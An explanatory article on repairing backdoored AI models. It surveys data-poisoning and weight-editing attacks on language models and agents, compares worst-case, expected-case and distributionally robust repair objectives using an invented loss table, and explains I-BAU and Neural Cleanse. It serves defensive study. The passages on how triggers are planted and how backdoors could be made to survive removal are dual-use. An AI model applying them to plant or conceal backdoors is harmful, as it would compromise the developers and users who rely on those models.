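# Choosing between worst-case and expected-case objectives when repairing compromised AI models

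## What is a compromised model, and what does the person repairing it not know?

A compromised model is an AI model that contains, or may contain, harmful behaviour that an attacker planted in it. The attacker might have slipped doctored examples into the training data or changed the finished model directly. Repair is anything done after training to remove the behaviour, from a short round of extra training to replacing the model. The person repairing the model, called the defender, rarely knows what the attacker did and often doesn't know whether there was an attacker at all. Most repairs also make the model somewhat worse at its ordinary work, so the defender has to choose what to design the repair for: the worst attack that seems possible, the attacks that seem likely, or something in between.

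### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model consists of code and weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers. Training sets the weights. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. During pretraining, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. During fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, until the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, learns in much the same way, with the correct category in place of the next token.

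A training algorithm can't distinguish what the developer wanted the model to learn from what an attacker added. If enough documents pair an odd phrase with an odd continuation, the model learns the pairing. Planting such documents is called data poisoning, and it usually produces a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker who has the weights can create a backdoor without any training, since editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

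*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to have a harmless backdoor. When the trigger, the words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", appears in an English text, the model continues in French. Without the trigger, it continues in English. The attack success rate is the share of 1,000 ordinary passages that the model continues in French after the trigger is added. If a defender trains the model to ignore the trigger and it then does worse on passages that never contained it, that drop is the lost capability. A good repair brings the attack success rate close to zero and loses little capability. The defender can easily measure lost capability, but can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

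### Why the threat looks practical

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, large models are fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of an enormous corpus is more text than anyone could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power well, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. Training each combination with three random seeds produced 72 models.

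The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This difference in share had no visible effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

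Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and the experiments did not include the clean post-training that a commercial model goes through before release. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included that stage and tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The backdoor survived this second stage. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally in the victim's own file paths, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

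On this evidence, reliably controlling an agent takes much more poisoned text than the few hundred documents needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% by poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. They also tried 0.0005%, about half a million tokens and so close to the earlier study's amount, but report only that the attack still worked some of the time.

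An attacker can spread a compromised model by publishing it, without tampering with anyone else's pretraining data, because developers often download checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that strangers have fine-tuned and shared. In November 2026, the Microsoft post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that post, tested backdoors in two open-weight models and three of the programs that connect such models to a computer. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the poisoned models beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing scores would have picked the compromised one. The paper adds that there is no established procedure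 for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique in use. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers had appended ordinary malware to the model files and tampered with the template that formats each prompt, but the models themselves had not learned any harmful behavior. A scan for that kind of tampering would miss a learned backdoor, so the result can't be used to estimate how common backdoors are. A defender who wants to plan for the likely attacks therefore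 has very little data to use.

### What the defender can do

Defenders have five broad kinds of repair, and each has its own requirements.

| Repair | What the defender does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Trains the model further on trusted examples and hopes that the backdoor fades | Clean data; the weights, or a service that allows fine-tuning |
| Pruning | Deletes neurons that do little on clean inputs, then usually fine-tunes | The weights; clean data |
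| Unlearning a reconstructed trigger | Works out the likely trigger and trains the model to behave normally when it appears | The weights; the trigger or a good guess at it; some clean data |
| Adversarial training | Searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them | The weights; a test for bad behaviour; a search that gets near the trigger |
| Retraining or replacement | Trains a new model on vetted data, or switches to another model | Vetted data and a large computing budget, or a model that the defender trusts |

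Some methods also need a trusted reference model, a clean model whose answers the repaired model learns to copy. Bouger and colleagues observe that removal methods typically require the trigger, a reference model or a lot of computing power. A defender who has just found a suspicious checkpoint may have none of these.

Simple repairs have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues took a model with a language-switching backdoor and trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly declined, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Bouger and colleagues found that 20 steps of clean training had no effect on the backdoors they had planted. Microsoft also cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove a backdoor.

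Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, compared several repairs for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Their defender has the weights, 300 vetted examples and a single report of a bad answer. Their own method measures how strongly each token of the reported prompt affects the probability of that answer, splits the tokens into two groups by this score, and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests with or without those tokens, and penalises any change in its behaviour on ordinary prompts. In one test, on a Llama model that also had to classify film reviews, the attack success rate was 95% before repair. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 92%, pruning with fine-tuning to 94%, an older unlearning method to 86%, and the new method to 1%.

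Some of this striking gap probably comes from the set-up. The method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned by default, and the reported prompt contained the trigger. A defender who has such a prompt is already very lucky. The accuracy figures are more useful for choosing an objective. On the same Llama model across four tasks, the new method lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points when there was a backdoor to remove, and by zero to two points when there was none. In these tests, a defender who repaired a clean model could therefore lose a little accuracy for no benefit.

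### What the defender does not know

The most basic unknown is whether the model has a backdoor. Ordinary testing won't settle this, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues pretrained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. A user's complaint won't settle it either. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the defender sees one unsafe answer and cannot tell whether a trigger caused it or the safety training missed that case. Theorists have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

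If there is a backdoor, the defender still has to find the trigger, which may be a string of nonsense or a file path that looks like any other. Microsoft has built a scanner that exploits three regularities in backdoored language models. These models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that poisoned them. Their attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input against each other, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. They also often respond to a damaged or partial trigger. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, scores suspicious pieces of it and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. It needs the model files, and it works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Backdoors that make a model write subtly insecure code, different every time, are harder to catch, and a careful attacker might prefer them.

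The defender also doesn't know what the planted behaviour is. In the experiments above, it ranges from producing gibberish to no longer refusing harmful requests to running a stranger's program. A defender who tests for unsafe answers will not notice an agent that runs one extra command and then finishes the job properly. This limits adversarial training, which can only remove behaviour that someone's test detects as bad.

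Finally, one model may hold several backdoors. Bouger and colleagues planted eight in the same model and removed them one at a time. Removing one sometimes weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but training away a backdoor that made the model print "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. Training away other backdoors almost never removed the ones that print a fixed sentence. All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the spread may come partly from the model learning to ignore strings of that form. Removing one backdoor may therefore remove others, but a defender has no good reason to assume that it did.

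### Repair as a game

We can model the situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker moves first, deciding whether to attack and, if so, which trigger, behaviour and route to use. As Syros and colleagues note, an attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint loses control of it and cannot choose who downloads it. The defender moves second and can examine the weights, perhaps with the help of a scanner's list of suspects or a bug report, before choosing a repair or deciding to do nothing. Users then send the model inputs, some of which may contain the trigger.

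The defender's loss is the harm from any remaining backdoor plus the capability lost in the repair. The attacker cares about the harm but probably not about the capability, so their interests are only partly opposed. An attacker who wants money is not trying to hurt this particular defender as much as possible, and many models have no attacker.

The defender has the advantage of moving second, as Souly and colleagues argue in defence of publishing their results: the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples, and the defender can then adapt to them. But an attacker who knows the usual repairs can prepare for them, and Bouger and colleagues concede that their findings could help someone design backdoors that survive the removal of other backdoors. The defender usually can't tell whether the model came from an adaptive attacker like this, from someone who copied an attack off the internet,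 or from neither.

The defender has to choose a repair without knowing which attack, if any, the model has suffered. A light fine-tune sacrifices almost no capability but may leave a dangerous backdoor in place. Replacing the model deals with nearly any attack on the old one, but loses good capability if the old one was clean. To rank the two repairs, the defender must choose which single measure of loss to minimise: the loss under the most damaging attack, the average loss given a guess at how likely each attack is, or the expected loss under the worst of several such guesses.

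## How do the worst-case, expected-case and distributionally robust objectives differ?

All three objectives can start from the same table of losses, with a row for each repair and a column for each attack. They differ in how they reduce a row to a single score.

### The loss table

Write θ for the repair and a for the attack, counting "no attack" as one of the possibilities. The defender's loss is

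L(θ, a) = C(θ) + λ H(θ, a)

Here C(θ) is the lost capability, for instance in percentage points on a benchmark. H(θ, a) is the residual harm, the damage that the planted behaviour still does after the repair. It depends on the remaining attack success rate, how often triggered inputs arrive and how much damage each one does. The harm weight λ is the number of points of capability the defender would give up to avoid one unit of harm.

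In the formula, a repair reduces capability by the same amount whatever the attack was. This is only roughly true, since the repair that Gao and colleagues tested could reduce accuracy more on a backdoored model than on a clean one. A bigger problem is that the defender can measure C but mostly has to guess H.

Suppose a defender is considering three possibilities: no attack, a simple trigger that ordinary repairs can weaken, and a hidden trigger that the defender's tools can't find. The defender can choose among three repairs. The light patch is a short round of fine-tuning on clean data. Broad unlearning trains the model to ignore a wide range of suspicious patterns. Replacement means switching to a weaker model that the defender trusts. With λ set to 1, the losses (all invented) are as follows.

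| Repair | No attack | Simple trigger | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light patch | 2 | 12 | 62 |
| Broad unlearning | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Replacement | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The "no attack" column shows only lost capability, since a clean model has no backdoor to do harm. Subtracting it from the other columns gives the residual harm. The light patch leaves 10 units of harm from a simple trigger and 60 from a hidden one, and broad unlearning leaves 2 and 30. Replacement leaves none, because it removes the compromised model.

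### Planning for the worst attack

The worst-case or minimax objective is

min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a)

Under the worst-case objective, the defender finds the most damaging attack against each repair from the uncertainty set, the set of attacks the repair has to guard against. The defender then chooses the repair with the smallest worst-case loss. In the example the largest losses are 62, 40 and 30, so the defender replaces the model. The statistician Abraham Wald set out this criterion in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945).

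The worst-case objective is attractive mainly because it needs no probabilities. Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, uses a table that lists the cost of repairing a system for each combination of a defender's configuration and an attacker's action. Rass prefers the worst-case (minimax) objective for security because data about attackers is often missing, inaccurate or untrustworthy. The resulting guarantee covers only the listed attacks, so an attack that the defender never thought of could be worse than the supposed worst case.

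The formula also reverses the order of events. The attacker planted the backdoor before the defender chose a repair, but the formula takes the maximum after θ is chosen, as if the attacker could respond to the repair. *Minimax Procedures*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this as a game in which the statistician commits first and an opponent called Nature then picks the most damaging possibility. A defender can use this setup as a precaution without believing that any attacker anticipated the repair.

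Minimax can also ignore large differences in loss outside the worst case. If the trusted model were worse, so that replacement lost 39 points instead of 30, the worst-case objective would still favour replacement over broad unlearning, because 39 is less than 40. The defender would lose one point less if there were a hidden trigger, but 29 points more if the model were clean. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* makes the same point with a graph of two procedures in which the one with the larger maximum risk is the sensible choice.

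### Averaging over the attacks

The expected-case or Bayesian objective requires a prior, π, which assigns a probability to each attack. The defender solves

min over θ of the sum over a of π(a) L(θ, a)

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) treated both the expected-case objective, which minimises average risk, and minimax, which minimises maximum risk. If the prior is 0.7 for no attack, 0.2 for a simple trigger and 0.1 for a hidden one, the expected loss of the light patch is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 62 = 10.0. The expected loss is 13.4 for broad unlearning and 30 for replacement, so the defender applies the patch.

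The same table therefore supports discarding the model under one objective and barely changing it under the other.

The patch comes out ahead largely because of the 10% probability assigned to the hidden trigger, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Even at that low probability, the trigger contributes 6.2 of the patch's expected loss of 10.0. With so little evidence from outside the laboratory, the 10% is not an estimate from data, and a defender could just as easily have chosen 3% or 25%.

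### Allowing for a wrong prior

The distributionally robust objective keeps the prior but allows for it to be wrong:

min over θ of the sup, over distributions Q within distance r of π, of the sum over a of Q(a) L(θ, a)

"Sup" is short for supremum, which here is the maximum. The distributions within distance r of π form the ambiguity set. For each repair, the defender finds the distribution in this set that gives the largest expected loss, then picks the repair for which that loss is smallest. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

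The example uses total variation distance, one of many ways to measure the distance between distributions. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With r = 0.1, up to ten percentage points of probability can move from any attacks to any others.

With this distance, we get the worst distribution by moving probability from the attack with the smallest loss to the attack with the largest. For the light patch, that means moving it from no attack (loss 2) to a hidden trigger (loss 62). Each unit of probability moved adds 60, so the worst expected loss is 10 + 60r. For broad unlearning, the same move adds 30 per unit, which gives 13.4 + 30r. Replacement stays at 30 because its loss doesn't depend on the attack. These formulas hold until r reaches 0.7, when all the probability of no attack has been moved.

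The general result in Kuhn and colleagues' survey gives the same answer. The worst expected loss is r times the largest loss, plus 1 − r times the average loss over the fraction 1 − r of the prior where losses are highest. For the light patch with r = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × 62 = 12.4 and the second is 9.6. The total is 22, which equals 10 + 60 × 0.2.

The lines for the patch and broad unlearning cross where 10 + 60r = 13.4 + 30r, at r ≈ 0.11. Broad unlearning reaches 30 at r ≈ 0.55. The defender should patch if r is below 0.11, use broad unlearning if r is between 0.11 and 0.55, and replace the model if r is higher. Eleven percentage points is a small margin of error for a guessed probability, so a defender with this table would need unusually good information to justify the patch.

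The distributionally robust objective equals the expected-case objective at r = 0, where the ambiguity set contains only the prior. It equals the worst-case objective at r = 1, where the set contains every distribution over the listed attacks, including the one that puts all probability on the worst attack. In the example, it leads to the worst-case choice once r reaches 0.55.

The theory of preferences also provides an argument for this objective. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* starts from axioms about how a person ranks options. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two gambles should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Under another, mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome shouldn't change their order. A person whose ranking satisfies these and a few more standard axioms acts as if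 they had a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. The theorem derives the set from the person's preferences, so a defender can't use it to choose r.

### Minimax regret

A defender might object that the worst-case objective penalizes repairs for losses that no repair could have avoided. If there is a hidden trigger, even the best of the three repairs loses 30. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested measuring each choice against the best choice in hindsight. A repair's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any available repair would have had under the same attack. Minimax regret means choosing the repair whose largest regret is smallest.

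In the example, the smallest losses are 2 with no attack, 12 with a simple trigger and 30 with a hidden one. The regrets are therefore:

| Repair | No attack | Simple trigger | Hidden trigger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light patch | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Broad unlearning | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Replacement | 28 | 18 | 0 | 28 |

Broad unlearning is clearly the best option. Replacement does badly because needlessly destroying a good model now counts as a mistake almost as serious as leaving a hidden backdoor in place.

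Switching from loss to regret doesn't change which repair an expected-case defender chooses. Each repair's expected regret is its expected loss minus 6.8, the average under the prior of the smallest loss achievable in hindsight, so both measures rank the repairs in the same order. The switch matters only when the defender takes a maximum over attacks or distributions.

*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) combines the two ideas by minimising expected regret under the worst distribution within some radius of a prior. In that paper's setting, which has linear costs and a distance other than total variation, the objective moves from expected cost to worst-case regret as the radius grows. In the example, using total variation distance, the patch has the smallest worst-case expected regret when the radius r is below about 0.15, and broad unlearning has the smallest for every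 larger r. Replacement is never the best choice by this measure, so a defender who cares about regret rather than loss could reasonably refuse to replace the model, even with no confidence in the prior.

A defender who optimizes for one robustness criterion may do poorly on another. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measured this for a seller who must set a price while knowing only the average and the upper limit of what buyers would pay. The pricing rule with the best guaranteed revenue could have a worst-case regret about 1.7 times the lowest achievable. The rule that minimized worst-case regret could guarantee as little as 45% of the best guaranteed revenue. A compromise rule achieved at least 92% of the best possible score on both criteria and on a third based on ratios. This figure was lower with less information, falling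 to 58% when the seller knew only the lower and upper limits.

These figures are for pricing, and we have no reason to expect the same ones for model repair. But broad unlearning is a similar compromise in the repair example. It has the smallest regret, and its worst-case loss (40) and expected loss (13.4) are each about a third above the lowest available. The patch's worst-case loss is more than twice the lowest, and replacement's expected loss is three times the lowest.

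### The least favourable prior

The worst-case objective doesn't specify a prior, but under regular conditions a worst-case defender makes the same choice as a Bayesian with a very pessimistic one, called the least favourable prior. For any prior, some repair has the smallest expected loss, and the least favourable prior makes this smallest loss as large as possible. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) states the classical result that, under these conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for such a prior.

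In the example, one least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to a hidden trigger. Under that prior, the expected losses are 62, 40 and 30, so a Bayesian replaces the model. No prior can raise the smallest expected loss above 30, because replacement always has a loss of 30. Replacement and the hidden trigger form a saddle point because no other option has a lower loss against a hidden trigger, and no other attack causes a higher loss when the defender replaces the model.

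Replacing the model is a best choice under any prior that gives a hidden trigger a probability of at least two thirds, so a defender who replaces it need not be certain that a trigger exists. The defender does, however, act like someone who thinks a hidden trigger is more likely than not.

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves a general version of the theorem for a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. It also allows the decision maker to randomise, which the example needs when the score is regret but not when it is loss. A defender who used broad unlearning with probability 14/15 and replacement with probability 1/15 would have an expected regret of 9.33 with either no attack or a hidden trigger, slightly better than the 10 that broad unlearning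 alone guarantees.

The matching worst prior for regret assigns probability one third to no attack and two thirds to a hidden trigger. It leaves some probability on a clean model, rather than making a hidden trigger certain, because regret also penalises needless repair. Under this prior, broad unlearning and replacement tie.

Grünwald and Dawid's result also implies that, for each radius r, the distributionally robust choice is the Bayesian choice against the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. In the example, that distribution moves a probability of r from "no attack" to "hidden trigger". A defender who uses r = 0.3 therefore acts like a Bayesian who puts the probability of a hidden trigger at 40% rather than 10%. If the probability of a simple trigger stays at 20%, the patch is best when the probability of a hidden trigger is below about 21%, broad unlearning is best from there to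 about 65%, and replacement is best above that.

*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) gives a broader reason to think in terms of priors. Under weak conditions, for any decision procedure that is not a Bayes solution for some prior, there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state of the world. A defender who rejects priors can therefore usually do no better than one who has a prior. The three objectives differ in which beliefs the defender acts on, so two defenders who argue about minimax may really be arguing about whether to treat a hidden trigger as a 10% risk or a 70% one.

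This equivalence doesn't make the worst-case choice reasonable. Rass accepts that minimax may be pessimistic compared with a better-informed Bayesian decision, but defends it because security managers usually lack the information. That defence is fair when the defender knows nothing, but weaker when they know a little, for example that a scanner found no suspicious triggers or that the model came from a reputable developer, because a least favourable prior over all the attacks doesn't reflect where the model came from.

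### When the settings matter more than the objective

Each objective has settings that the defender must choose, such as the uncertainty set, and these can change the answer as much as the choice of objective does. If the defender leaves the hidden trigger out of the uncertainty set, the largest losses are 12 for the patch, 12 for broad unlearning and 30 for replacement. The patch ties for the smallest of these and is better on a clean model, so this worst-case defender would sensibly apply it, as the expected-case defender would. A repair designed for the worst case over a narrow set of attacks may therefore be no more cautious than one designed for the average over a broad set.

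Making the set too large causes a different problem. Suppose the defender adds an attack that also compromises the source of the replacement model, so that all three repairs lose 100. Every repair's largest loss is now 100, so the three tie under the worst-case objective. Minimax regret still selects broad unlearning, because an attack that causes the same loss under every repair causes no regret.

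The harm weight is just as important. The losses in the table assume λ = 1, but the same lost capability and residual harm give these choices for other values:

| Objective | Light patch | Broad unlearning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | λ below 0.27 | λ from 0.27 to 0.67 | λ above 0.67 |
| Distributionally robust, r = 0.3 | λ below 0.59 | λ from 0.59 to 1.61 | λ above 1.61 |
| Expected case | λ below 1.74 | λ from 1.74 to 5.88 | λ above 5.88 |

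A worst-case defender with λ = 0.25 patches the model, while an expected-case defender with λ = 6 replaces it. Harm weights could plausibly differ this much. The same backdoored model might write game dialogue at one company and run commands on production servers at another, and the second company should care far more about each triggered input. For an expected-case defender, harm weight and probability enter the loss only as a product, so doubling λ has the same effect on the choice as doubling the probability of every attack. Someone who says they are "planning for the worst" may just mean that a successful attack would be very harmful, which an expected-case calculation can already handle.

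An experiment from finance also suggests that an objective's name can be a poor guide to how it behaves. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) used 300 past monthly returns to study an investor dividing money between cash and ten risky assets in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*. They compared an exact probabilistic method, which traded expected return against the chance of losing money, with three worst-case methods. Each worst-case method protected against every return in a set of adjustable size. Enlarging the set generally reduced both the chance of loss and the expected return.

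When the historical returns were exactly right, two of the three worst-case methods came very close to the probabilistic one, whose chance of loss was at most two or three percentage points lower. When the team randomly changed each return by up to 2%, at least one worst-case method always beat the probabilistic one. The changes hardly affected the most cautious of the three. The team ran this as a single random trial but reports that such results are typical.

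The investor had 300 observations, yet errors of 2% were enough to cancel the advantage of the probabilistic method. A defender guessing the probability of a hidden trigger has far less evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. In the running example, raising that probability from 10% to 22% and lowering the probability of "no attack" by the same amount makes the patch the wrong choice.

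## How does worst-case repair work, and how far does it reach?

The defender in the running example could find the worst attack by comparing three numbers, but a real model has more possible triggers than anyone could list. A worst-case defender therefore has to search for the most damaging trigger, change the weights so that the trigger stops working, and search again, because the repaired model may have a different weak spot. The clearest example is I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed for image classifiers in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*.

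### One trigger for every image

I-BAU needs the compromised classifier and a small set of n clean images, xᵢ, with their correct labels, yᵢ. It solves

min over θ of max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ B, of (1/n) × the sum over i of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the classifier's weights, f_θ(x) is its output for image x, and ℓ measures how wrong that output is. The perturbation δ is a pattern of pixel changes that stands in for the trigger. Its size, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The uncertainty set contains every pattern of size B or less.

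The same δ goes onto every image because that is how a trigger works. A sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit has to work on any photograph of a stop sign. Ordinary adversarial training deals with a different attacker, who already has a particular image and computes a change for that image alone. Its formula puts the maximum inside the sum:

min over θ of (1/n) × the sum over i of max over δᵢ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

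An attacker who can tailor the change to each input can do at least as much damage as one who must reuse a single pattern. Ordinary adversarial training therefore prepares the model for a stronger attack than a backdoor, while I-BAU uses a smaller uncertainty set that is closer to the actual threat.

The inner search looks for a pattern that makes the correct label less likely, since the defender doesn't know which wrong label the attacker chose. The outer step trains the model to give the correct label when that pattern is present. Some other unlearning methods only train the model away from the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that lowering one label's score raises all the others, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong label. An attack success rate that counts only the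 original label would then make the repair look perfect.

Unlike the loss in the running example, I-BAU's formula has no separate term for lost capability, but it protects accuracy indirectly. The uncertainty set includes the blank pattern, δ = 0, so the maximum is never lower than the loss on the clean images.

### Why alternating between the two steps is unstable

The obvious approach is to find the worst pattern for the current weights, train against it for a step, and repeat. Zeng, Chen and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing technique for finding shared patterns. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and varied a lot from run to run.

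They blame two problems. First, the existing technique builds a shared pattern by adding up patterns computed for single images, and these can cancel each other out. Second, each training step treats the trigger as fixed while the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the search has found the exact maximum, but a few steps of gradient search on a neural network rarely finds it. They add that the theorem assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

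I-BAU tries to account for the way the worst trigger moves as the weights change. Write G(δ, θ) for the average loss in the formula, and δ(θ) for the pattern that the search finds when the weights are θ. The defender wants to reduce G(δ(θ), θ), in which θ appears twice. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇_θ G + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ G

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the trigger stays fixed. Simple alternation uses only this term. The second term combines how the trigger responds to the weights, ∇δ(θ), with how the loss responds to the trigger, ∇_δ G. Their sum is the implicit hypergradient.

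Standard software easily computes every part of this except ∇δ(θ). To get that, suppose the search has reached a peak, where ∇_δ G = 0. If the weights change slightly, the pattern must change too for this slope to stay at zero. Differentiating the condition gives

∇δ(θ) = −(∇²_δδ G)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ G

where ∇²_δδ G describes how the slope changes with the pattern, and ∇²_δθ G how it changes with the weights. These matrices are too large to compute in full, so I-BAU approximates the product it needs with about five rounds of an iterative solver. Each round of repair then goes as follows:

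1. Start from a blank pattern and take several steps that increase the loss, staying within the bound B.
2. Estimate how that pattern would respond to a change in the weights.
3. Update the weights using both terms of the hypergradient.

The formula for ∇δ(θ) is exact only where ∇_δ G = 0, and there the second term vanishes anyway, so the second term is approximate wherever it makes a difference. Zeng, Chen and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with other optimisation methods that tolerate rough estimates of curvature. Their experiment is more persuasive. With I-BAU, a single update was enough to disable the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell much more smoothly. But I-BAU also replaced the technique for finding shared patterns, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the hypergradient.

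### What I-BAU removed

The team tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images in 43 categories. They poisoned 20% of the training images with one of seven triggers, which ranged from a white square to patterns invisible to the eye. In most tests, each trigger led to a single wrong label. In the "all-to-all" test, a white square shifted each image's label to the next one, and in the hardest test, one model contained all seven triggers, each with its own label. The defender had 5,000 clean images and set B to 10.

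| Test | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single triggers | 84.8–85.4 | 82.3–84.1 | 98.3–100 | 3.4–18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 86.4 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, seven triggers | 86.0 | 77.4 | 98.4 | 13.0 |
| GTSRB, single triggers | 97.4–98.1 | 97.8–99.4 | 99.2–100 | 0.2–5.1 |
| GTSRB, all-to-all | 97.1 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 0.04 |
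| GTSRB, seven triggers | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 4.2 |

With ten labels, random guessing would pick the attacker's label about 10% of the time, so most of the CIFAR-10 results are close to complete removal. Accuracy on traffic signs rose because the repair also trained the model on 5,000 new clean images.

The CIFAR-10 results for single triggers make I-BAU look somewhat better than they should. For each attack, the team reported I-BAU at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival method. This is fair for comparing methods, but a real defender couldn't choose that stopping point, because identifying the most effective rival requires knowing the attack success rate.

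I-BAU also worked with very little clean data. Against one CIFAR-10 attack, it cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 4% using only 100 clean images. In this test, the shortage of data reduced the model's accuracy rather than its protection. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9% with 100 images, but only to 82.2% with 2,500.

### Searching once, or searching somewhere else

Earlier methods also looked for a trigger and then removed it, but in two separate steps. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) finds, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the method treats that label as backdoored and the patch as an approximation of the trigger. It then repairs the model by pruning the neurons that respond to the patch or by training the model to ignore it.

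Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that works, which is nearly the reverse of I-BAU's search for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit. The bigger difference is that I-BAU searches again after changing the weights.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that most labels have no backdoor, on the grounds that an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't plant many. So although it looks for the worst trigger, it also relies on a belief about likely attackers. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of five of the seven single-trigger attacks to below 9%. It reduced the all-to-all attack's success rate only from 85.0% to 82.9%, and it detected nothing in the model with seven triggers.

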